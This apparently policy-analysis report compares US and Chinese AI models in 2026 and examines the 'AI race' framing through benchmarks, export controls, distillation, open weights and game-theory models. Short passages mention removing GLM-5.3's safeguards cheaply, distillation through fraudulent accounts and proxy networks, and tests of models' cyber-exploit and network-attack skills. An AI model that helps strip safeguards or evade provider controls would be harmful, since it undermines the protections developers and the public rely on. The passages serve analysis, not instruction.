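| Epoch AI | General ability | Best Chinese models, 2023–2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | Five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| CAISI | Four fields | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI | Narrow cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| scaling01 | ECI, preliminary | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

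Stanford University's AI Index 2026 put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026). In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a lead of around 3 percent and called it the lowest on record.

When scores are near the maximum, a small gap between them can hide a large difference in error rates. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro scored 90 percent on graduate-level science questions and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent, so V4 Pro made two and a half times as many mistakes. On a harder test of converting programs from one language to another, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent.

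Evidence from the autumn of 2026 is mixed. In September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu's newest model could build complete software exploits on its own, five months after Mythos Preview first did so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also found that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In late November, Ahmed (2026) suggested in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature Chinese chips and a crackdown on distillation. The most careful measurements of general ability put the lag in 2026 at roughly four to eight months.

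### Why the tests disagree

Developers choose which results to publish, and public benchmark tasks can end up in a model's training data. According to DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI estimated an eight-month gap, relying partly on tests that developers could not see in advance. V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on a public set of programming problems and by 16 points on CAISI's private programming test. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on the private test.

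CAISI is not a neutral judge, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions, so it is unlikely that the model did badly because CAISI ran it incorrectly. Developers could not practise for the private programming test, but that test may also measure a different skill. GLM-5.3 came second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on an outside test of difficult software projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*.

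Unreleased models make the true lag longer than the public one. scaling01 notes that Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, so the lag in exploit-building is about four months counted from Anthropic's announcement and nearly six from internal use. Chinese companies also use their models before release, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing, perhaps by a month.

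The lag can also shorten when American progress speeds up, even if the difference in ability stays the same. A Chinese model eight points behind on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI) has a lag of eight months if the US frontier rises by 12 points a year, but four months if it rises by 24. Something like this may have happened in 2026. At the end of 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 on the index and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored 145.3, a difference of 8.7 points. In the first months of 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were eight points and four months behind the best closed ones.

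CAISI also compared the cost of V4 Pro with that of GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53 percent less to 41 percent more. The difference depends on how a task uses tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. DeepSeek charges more than OpenAI for new input but less for output and for input that its servers have stored from an earlier step.

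For example, a task with 100,000 stored input tokens, 10,000 new ones and 20,000 output tokens costs about 9 cents with V4 Pro and 10.5 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. If all the input is new, the task costs 26 cents with V4 Pro and 17 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. A buyer who needs only this level of ability may therefore find no American lead. But developers can charge less than their costs, and a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support.

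### DeepSeek as a test of the controls

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and its R1 reasoning model a month later. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that both models relied on Nvidia's H800. Nvidia had designed that chip to comply with the first US controls.

DeepSeek's models were efficient, but much of the gain was in line with general progress. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about six times as much compute to train GPT-4 as DeepSeek used for V3. An updated V3 scored 136.5 on Epoch's index, compared with 125.8 for GPT-4, but GPT-4 was 21 months older. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every eight months, the published estimate used in the earlier lag calculation, then matching a model 21 months later takes about a sixth as much compute. DeepSeek beat that trend because V3 was also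 stronger than GPT-4, but it did so by less than a factor of six.

Comparisons between DeepSeek's R1 and American models from early 2025 depend heavily on which American model is chosen. xAI's Grok 3 used almost 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month as Grok 3, used about eight times as much compute as R1 and scored higher than both. Grok 3 is therefore a poor guide to how much compute American companies needed to reach this level of performance.

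Critics of export controls saw R1 as proof that the controls had failed, because a Chinese company had come close to the frontier with chips that were legal to export. Jin and colleagues treat the two DeepSeek models as evidence that China can innovate under constraint. Supporters of the controls replied that it was too early to judge. The H800 was nearly as good as the H100, and Chinese companies that bought it before the October 2023 rules could keep using it for years. R1 therefore mainly tested the weak 2022 rule, and showed little about what would happen once American developers had moved to much faster chips that Chinese companies could not legally buy.

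If supporters of export controls are right, DeepSeek should have fallen further behind as its chips aged, and so far it has. R1 came out four months after OpenAI previewed o1, its first reasoning model. Epoch AI gave V3.2, from December 2025, about the same score as OpenAI's o4-mini, which was more than seven months older. CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for V4 Pro in April 2026. But these are three results for one company, based on different measures, and DeepSeek's own research decisions may explain some of the growing lag. Rented and smuggled chips also make it hard to tell how much compute any Chinese developer had.

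### Newer models from Moonshot, Alibaba and Zhipu

Other Chinese companies have since caught up with DeepSeek. In November 2025, CAISI rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as the best Chinese model at its release and saw growing depth in China's AI industry. A chip shortage or poor decisions at one company would therefore slow China's overall progress less than before.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot reported that the model beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks and Fable 5 on 12. scaling01 points out that none of the 35 covered cybersecurity and few tested mathematics. When Epoch AI tested Kimi K3 on very hard mathematics problems, it did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

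In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government researchers also found a wide gap in offensive cyber skills. In a test with 41 real software flaws, the most capable models ran code of their choice, the most serious outcome, in an average of 20 cases, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The network had no active defenders, so the results do not show whether any of these models could break into a well-defended company.

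Alibaba's Qwen models are also close to the Chinese frontier, although Kimi K3 ranked above Qwen3.7-Max on Artificial Analysis's index. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that Alibaba trained its September 2025 model, Qwen3-Max, with about four times as much compute as DeepSeek used for V3. The controls did not stop Chinese companies from increasing their training compute beyond early 2025 levels, but American training runs grew too.

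### Distillation

Distillation works because a model's answers contain much of what it has learned. The developer of a weaker model (the student) sends many problems to a stronger one (the teacher) and saves its answers. It then trains the student to make those answers more likely. In mathematical terms, training adjusts the student's parameters to minimise

− Σ log p(y | x)

where *x* is a problem, *y* is the teacher's answer and *p* is the probability the student assigns to that answer. If the answers include working, the student learns the steps as well as the result. In a weaker form of distillation, the teacher only grades answers that the student writes.

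A model that copies a stronger model's answers avoids a lot of searching for correct ones. If a model solves a certain type of problem once in a hundred tries on its own, it needs about 100 attempts to produce one correct solution to learn from. A teacher model that succeeds 80 percent of the time needs 1.25 attempts on average, or one-eightieth as many.

Anthropic has reported several times that it traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, though scaling01 notes that their full extent is unknown. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite federal investigations that found major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and location-hiding proxy networks to collect outputs from American models. The committees conclude that much of China's apparent progress depends on abilities extracted this way, and that American companies also supply training data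 for Chinese models.

This is good evidence that distillation happened, but it does not measure how much Chinese models gained. scaling01 looked for indirect evidence and found that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index since about August to October 2025. Distillation could explain that, but catching up may also be easier than leading, and developers can train specifically for the skills the index tests. The comparison also used the two fastest-improving Chinese companies, which exaggerates the trend.

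Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, so it teaches little about requests the other model refuses. Safeguards on American models block many requests for help with cyberattacks, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why distillation gave Kimi K3 little skill in this area. GLM-5.3 did much better only a month later, so Chinese developers may have found other ways to train this skill.

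Distillation also takes time. If a company needs one month to collect answers and three to train a model, it will stay at least four months behind the models it copies. It cannot copy an unreleased model, and it needs its own research to take the lead. Distillation also does not give it more chips for running the finished model.

### Open weights and their use abroad

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, though Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max private. Once people have downloaded the weights, no government can recall them. Users can modify the model, rename it and build it into other products. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs only a few thousand dollars in compute.

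A developer can control an open-weight model only until its release. Zhipu delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it strengthened the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, but this could only affect models not yet published. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The developer can take legal action against a user who breaks the licence, but it cannot switch off the user's copy.

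Hardware still limits who can run the largest models. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3's weights take up 2,800 gigabytes, so a user needs about 20 H200s just to hold them in memory. Commey says a user has access to a model like this only when they have both the weights and the hardware. Anyone can download the file, but most people would have to rent the chips or pay a company that already runs the model.

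The House committees found that Chinese models are widely used across the US economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best American models. They also found that much of this use is hard to track. The committees obtained documents or briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of the programming tool Cursor. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to these cheaper, open alternatives.

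Jin and colleagues used public records to measure adoption. Chinese and American developers took up the main open models at similar rates just after release, but growth levelled off sooner in the United States. Researchers in the two countries referred to Chinese models at broadly similar rates. US patents hardly mention these models, but patents probably understate commercial use because companies may prefer not to disclose that they rely on a Chinese model.

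The controls may have encouraged openness. Around major US policy announcements, developers made an average of 0.143 extra copies per week of each Chinese language-model project on the software site GitHub, compared with 0.012 for each American project. This is consistent with the idea that uncertainty about foreign technology makes local, modifiable models more attractive. But the timing alone cannot establish a cause, because Chinese companies were also releasing many more models in these years. Alibaba published more than 100 from one family in 2024, and Chinese policy had promoted open-source software before the chip controls began.

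### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

A June 2026 licence requirement led Anthropic to turn off its Mythos and Fable models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the requirement covered even foreign nationals living in the United States. The Commerce Department reportedly imposed it because Anthropic had announced that a preview of its best model had found critical security flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

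Anthropic could not have complied just by blocking foreign internet addresses, because an American company might employ a Canadian engineer in Texas. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of everyone who used its models through that company. It turned the models off instead, and companies and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no contractual remedy.

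The government eased the restriction within weeks. It first let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to about 100 businesses and federal agencies, according to Tech.co's *China Rivals Mythos With New Cybersecurity AI Model*.

The episode showed that Washington can cut off access to a closed model almost at once, but the cutoff probably held China back very little. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in the same month and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. Commey argues that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a similar one. At the illustrative rates Commey assumes, a sophisticated adversary would find a substitute after about 1.05 years on average and ordinary defenders after 1.43 years, so the restriction would delay defenders longer. In practice, the order did cut off friendly users who had no comparable model of their own.

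It also gave US allies a reason to depend less on American companies. Woodward and Rogoyski advise smaller countries to negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models and to keep open-weight models as a backup. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so following that advice could increase China's influence, although Beijing could also stop companies from publishing future models.

### What the lag cannot show

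A short lag does not mean that the export controls had no effect. In simple terms,

observed lag = lag without controls + effect of controls

The size of the lag between US and Chinese models does not show how much export controls contributed to it. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the controls may have added four months to a lag that would otherwise have been three, or they may have added nothing. Epoch AI's series begins in 2023, after the first controls, so it includes no earlier period for comparison. Distillation makes the controls' effect harder to isolate, because it can shorten the lag while a chip shortage lengthens it.

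A large effect on compute can also be a small effect in months. With effective compute growing twelvefold a year, as in the earlier lag calculation, a control that halved China's effective compute would add only

ln 2 / ln 12 = 0.28 years

or just over three months. The estimates for 2026 differ by twice that. Benchmark results could therefore easily miss a control that cost China half its compute.

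Benchmarks also don't measure how much AI a country can run. A test needs only one copy of a model, while an economy or an army may need millions running at once. If the United States has six times as much compute and both countries use equally efficient models, it can run six times as many copies. If the Chinese model needs 50 percent more compute for each task, the ratio rises to nine. This difference in scale could matter more than a few months' lag in capability for companies putting AI into offices and factories, or for developers using many copies to speed up their own research.

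Chinese models with open weights can run on chips outside China, so their use depends less on China's own chip supply. CAISI ran V4 Pro on Nvidia H200s and B200s in American data centres, and any company with enough hardware can do the same. Export controls can limit how many models Chinese companies train and how many customers they serve, but do little to stop the rest of the world from using those models.

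## Evidence on the race framing

If the United States and China are racing for a prize that only one of them can win, a lead of a few months could decide the outcome; otherwise, it is closer to an ordinary commercial advantage. The race framing combines four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

| Claim | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Both states seek the same goal | Plans, budgets and projects aimed at the same technology |
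| There is a finish line | A level of ability after which later arrivals no longer matter |
| Arriving first brings a lasting advantage | A lead that rivals cannot close by copying, spying or spending |
| Speed decides who arrives first | Signs that moving faster, for example with fewer safety rules, changes who wins |

People who talk about a race have different goals in mind. Some mean building artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Others mean building superintelligence, AI that is far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some officials instead want American companies to sell most of the world's AI.

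### The case for the framing

Advocates of the race framing can point to a plan China's State Council published in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a Transformer article critical of the framing, says American fears of losing the race began with that plan. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that China's progress "should concern all Americans" and called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

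Official language has since become more direct. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 begins with the claim that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial ..." (RAND, *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

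The fullest arguments for the race framing come from people who have worked at AI companies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence "will give a decisive economic and military advantage". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies build powerful AI quickly and deny rivals the chips to do the same.

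Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, set out the reasoning behind such views:

1. AI systems become able to do most AI research themselves, so the number and skill of human researchers no longer limit progress.
2. The country with the best AI then improves fastest, and its lead grows.
3. It uses the lead to develop new weapons, such as coordinated drone swarms, missile defences good enough to stop a nuclear strike, or cyberattacks that disable an enemy's ability to retaliate.
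4. It can then make other countries stop their AI programmes, by threat or by force, which makes the lead permanent.

Advocates call the result a decisive strategic advantage. Most do not want to use it for conquest. Aschenbrenner suggests that once the United States is clearly going to win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the technology. Another argument for being ahead is that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of that time to make its AI safe. As Amadori and colleagues point out, these writers don't confidently predict an American victory. They think the United States must hurry because they regard China as a serious contender.

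### Finish lines and lasting leads

Whether a lead of months could be decisive depends on how fast AI improves. By the earlier lag formula, if effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a leader that is six months ahead has about 3.5 times as much as the follower. If automated research raised growth to a thousandfold a year, the same six months would mean about 32 times as much, and the leader could do far more in those months.

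This version of the race has a finish line only if AI research accelerates sharply. If progress stays gradual, rivals can keep up or interfere before anyone gains a decisive advantage. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this acceleration are arguably visible already, because AI systems now do so much of the programming at AI companies. They also say the future course is highly uncertain, since new ideas must still pass through procurement, production and everyday use.

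Even a sudden leap might not bring a lasting monopoly. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published an argument that Chinese companies would probably reach superintelligence soon after American ones, and that the United States also failed to keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that a nuclear power could take countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Nobody can test that claim in advance, but it matters because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons has not lost in the sense Aschenbrenner describes.

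American officials disagree about what winning the AI race means. According to Transformer, senior members of the Biden administration worried about which country would reach AGI first. Under Trump, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction", and David Sacks, then the administration's lead official on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. A competition for market share has no definite end, because countries can gain or lose share every year.

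The evidence that speed decides the winner is thin too. At a 2025 summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that countries must give up safety rules to win, and argues that good rules often help innovation. Much of the research behind that argument concerns environmental regulation, so it is only indirect evidence about AI. In the earlier comparison of models, one analyst guessed that American companies spend perhaps a month longer on safety testing than Chinese ones. By that rough estimate, dropping the extra testing would add about a month to a lead of four to eight months and leave the gap in compute unchanged.

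### Racing and safety

If speed does matter, competitors have a reason to neglect safety. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In their model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, where *s* is the chance that the team's AI will be safe if the team wins. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins.

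A team scores 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team scores 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The other team can win only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. It gains by doing so if *s* − Δ is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), or in other words if *s* is greater than Δ/*e*. To stay ahead, the leader therefore chooses

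s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

Both sides of the debate can use this result. It supports Aschenbrenner's point that a larger lead leaves more room for caution, which is a safety argument for chip controls that widen the lead. But it also implies that enmity is dangerous in itself. A policy that widens the lead by a fifth but raises enmity by a third makes the outcome less safe.

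Information can increase the danger as well. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and enmity is total. If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, each chooses a safety level of 0.5. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead, which averages 0.33. This knowledge makes the winner safer only when the lead is above 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

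Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager examine the effect of information between rivals in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. In their two-team example, a team becomes less cautious when it learns that its rival is close behind and more cautious when it learns that its rival is far behind. Published estimates of China's lag in 2026 range from about one to eight months, so an American developer could find support for either more or less caution.

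The model assumes a single winner and treats safety purely as a disadvantage. Relaxing these assumptions could change its conclusions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which safety research can raise overall risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner. In that model, too, there are particular dangers when competitors are closely matched.

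### Whether a race defeats its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept race advocates' assumptions but argue that a race to superintelligence would still be a mistake. If superintelligence could overcome nuclear deterrence, China would have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project was finished. If it could defeat the army of a great power, losing control of it would endanger the country that built it. The few people in charge of it would also have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, which would threaten the democracy the project was supposed to defend.

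The prediction of a preventive attack is the most doubtful part. Rendall and colleagues think leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving at an explosive rate.

States might be unable to avoid a race even if it would leave everyone worse off. A simple game shows why the payoffs matter. Two states each choose to race or hold back, and the table gives one state's payoffs.

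| Choice | Other side holds back | Other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 3 | 0 |
| Race, if racing alone pays 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Race, if fear of losing control cuts that to 2 | 2 | 1 |

If racing alone is worth 4, each state does better by racing, because it gets 4 instead of 3 when the other holds back and 1 instead of 0 when the other races. Both states therefore race and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

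If racing alone has a payoff of only 2, the best choice depends on what the other side does. Let *p* be the chance that it holds back. Holding back then yields 3*p* on average and racing yields 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1, so holding back is better when *p* is above one half. Katzke and Futerman call this situation a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. With those numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will too is above 11 percent.

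The probability of losing control needed to turn one game into the other depends on how bad losing control would be. If losing control has a payoff of 0, the same as being the only one to hold back, its probability must exceed 25 percent before the payoff from racing alone falls below 3. If losing control has a payoff of −6, the probability must exceed only 10 percent. Two people who agree on the probability can therefore still disagree about racing if one of them thinks defeat by China would be nearly as bad as losing control.

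A government may also race to build a technology it fears. In an example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, but a 20 percent chance that China will build one if they do not. If they regard the two outcomes as equally bad, they will build theirs. They would not if they put the chance of China building one below 10 percent, so their beliefs about China matter as much as their beliefs about the technology.

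Verification can change those beliefs. Suppose that in the trust dilemma above, American officials think there is a 40 percent chance that China is holding back, which is too low for them to do the same. Inspectors then visit China and find nothing. If inspections catch 70 percent of secret projects and never raise false alarms, the chance rises to

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.69

and holding back becomes the better choice. Inspections that caught just over a third of secret projects would be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, reassurance alone does not help, because racing pays 4 even against a state that is certain to hold back. Inspections would have to deter cheating through the threat that the other side would start racing too.

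Katzke and Futerman consider verification feasible because a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, which inspectors could distinguish from ordinary civilian AI. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training runs spread over many sites, could make this harder. The unexplained gap in Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed is another reason for caution. A treaty would probably be easier to verify for a few enormous sites than for many smaller ones.

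### The arms-race analogy

Specialists mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole, though many people use it. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that scholars tend to give the same reason, that an arms race involves a particular kind of weapon, whereas AI has uses throughout the economy. Many of the same scholars accept that states may race to develop specific military uses of AI. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) similarly predicted many separate AI arms races, involving many countries, instead of one between the United States and China.

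The comparison also makes the rivalry seem easier to measure than it is. Governments could count battleships and missiles, but, as Rendall and colleagues note, AI is hard to count and tests of its abilities are imprecise. Each side may therefore overestimate its own position or panic about the other's. Rendall and colleagues add that AI development does not yet have the secrecy and technology controls that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

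The United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946, and Hatz reports one researcher's conclusion that the Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. China could see Aschenbrenner's proposed deal the same way, because it would get an offer only after it had lost. Prestige drove much of the space race, which may make it a closer parallel than nuclear history for some of the US-China rivalry.

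### Race language in news and politics

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) were among the first to examine race language as a risk in itself. They distinguished the dangers of an actual race from those of talk of one, and warned that either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They treated the language as partly grounded in fact, since governments were announcing ambitious goals and companies were competing for scarce researchers.

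The largest count of race language covers articles from 2012 to 2019, before chatbots became popular. Ghosh and Loustaunau (2021), in *RheFrameDetect*, used articles supplied by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. They worked with CSET's analysts to write rules for recognising language that presents AI as a competition, such as "arms race", "rivalry" or "win". Paid annotators then read about 19,000 articles.

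Of the 14,072 articles that discussed AI, 942 (6.7 percent) described it as a competition. The share was 7.1 percent at the news agency Reuters and 8.0 percent at Defense One, a military news site. These shares may seem low given how familiar the phrase "AI race" is, and they include competition between companies, so the share about rival states must be smaller still. Two annotators agreed on 97 percent of the articles they both read, though they would have agreed on about 87 percent if each had picked 6.7 percent of the articles at random as describing a competition.

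The evidence from politics consists of close readings, with no comparable count. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony. One of three recurring themes was what Leach calls AI nationalism, the belief that American AI companies advance the country's values and interests. An Nvidia executive urged senators to protect the American lead, and the head of a small AI company warned them not to copy China's state-driven regulation. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

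Leach chose passages to illustrate each theme and did not measure how often each one came up. The study is good evidence that industry witnesses and senators used similar arguments, but it cannot show that the witnesses persuaded the senators, since Coons, for example, could have reached the same view without hearing from any company.

### What China is trying to achieve

Chinese government plans emphasize using AI more than being first to build a particular system. The AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. It aims to spread AI through industry, raise growth and cope with an ageing population, and these aims are close to the policy that would follow from Jeffrey Ding's theory. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Transformer also points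 out that Beijing has made no concerted effort to gather the country's compute in one place, which a state project to build AGI would require.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University concluded in a 2025 paper, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". A later article with the same argument is titled *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*.

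Some evidence points the other way, most of it from companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues cite a report that Alibaba's chief executive made AGI the company's primary objective, and they include Alibaba among the large companies explicitly aiming for superintelligence. The government has moved a little in the same direction. Its five-year plan of March 2026 says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence".

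That sentence is hard to interpret. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose" AI, and exploring several paths is a modest commitment. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who heads a general AI institute in Beijing, argues that AGI must be able to act in the physical world. A country can therefore pursue AGI without having the same goal as OpenAI.

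Spending is ambiguous evidence of China's aims. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But a company that can't buy enough chips has good reason to spend less on them and concentrate on efficiency. Export controls may therefore explain some of the Chinese restraint that critics of the race framing describe. The location of China's compute is more informative. ChinaTalk estimates that 36 percent of it is outside the country, where it would be of little use to a secret state project.

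The available evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and that some of its companies want to build AGI, but it does not suggest that the state has organised a race to superintelligence. A secret programme might not appear in public documents, although a large one would need enough chips and electricity that outsiders might notice.

### Surveys and experiments

If race language influences policy, it should change what people support. Experiments that test this are very rare. The clearest example, GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, comes from a 2018 survey of Americans by researchers then at Oxford University. They randomly assigned respondents to read one of three short news articles or none:

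- One argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China, and quoted a national security official.
- Another warned that an arms race could lead to a catastrophic war, and quoted Elon Musk.
- The last gave the same warning, but quoted Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then said whether they agreed that the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some of its advantages. On average they weakly agreed with both. The two answers were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05, so most people did not see a need to choose between competing and cooperating.

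Only the article quoting Musk had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent. The article about staying ahead of China changed little. The Musk result may be due to the messenger or to chance, because the Hawking article gave much the same warning without a clear effect, and testing three articles on two questions gave six chances to find one.

The experiment also could not measure the effect of calling the situation a race, because everyone, including those who read no article, first saw a statement that leading analysts believe an AI arms race is beginning. It could measure the effect of adding an argument to that statement. A direct test would describe the same facts to two randomly assigned groups, using the word "race" with only one of them.

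Ordinary polls suggest that answers depend heavily on how the question is worded. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 Americans to rate from 0 to 10 how important it was for their country to lead the world in AI. Of those asked, 72 percent answered 6 or higher and 37 percent answered 10. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, an April 2026 poll by Change Research, found that most voters, when made to choose, preferred stricter rules even if the lead might pass to China. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) describes another poll that found more support for guardrails, although a campaign group for artists commissioned the poll.

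These results are compatible because people can want their country to lead and still want AI companies to follow safety rules, and RAND did not ask them to choose between the two. A politician could cite whichever poll supported their argument. The polls also had different samples, so comparing them is a less reliable way to measure the effect of the question than an experiment that varied only the question.

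Evidence from China is even more limited. The Jamestown Foundation's *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI* collected 1,028 responses from students at two leading universities in Beijing, and 60.7 percent of respondents believed that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. Elite students are not typical of the country, but some may become officials or AI researchers. A wider survey, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that Chinese respondents preferred national to international regulation of AI. Americans had no clear preference, while people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom favoured international rules.

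### Whether the framing serves companies

Critics say that companies promote the race framing because they profit from it. There is plenty of evidence that companies use it in lobbying. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America "must win the AI war". Scale AI had won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website telling Californians that a proposed AI safety law would let China take the lead.

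OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. According to a report that Transformer cites, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found similar arguments against antitrust and privacy rules.

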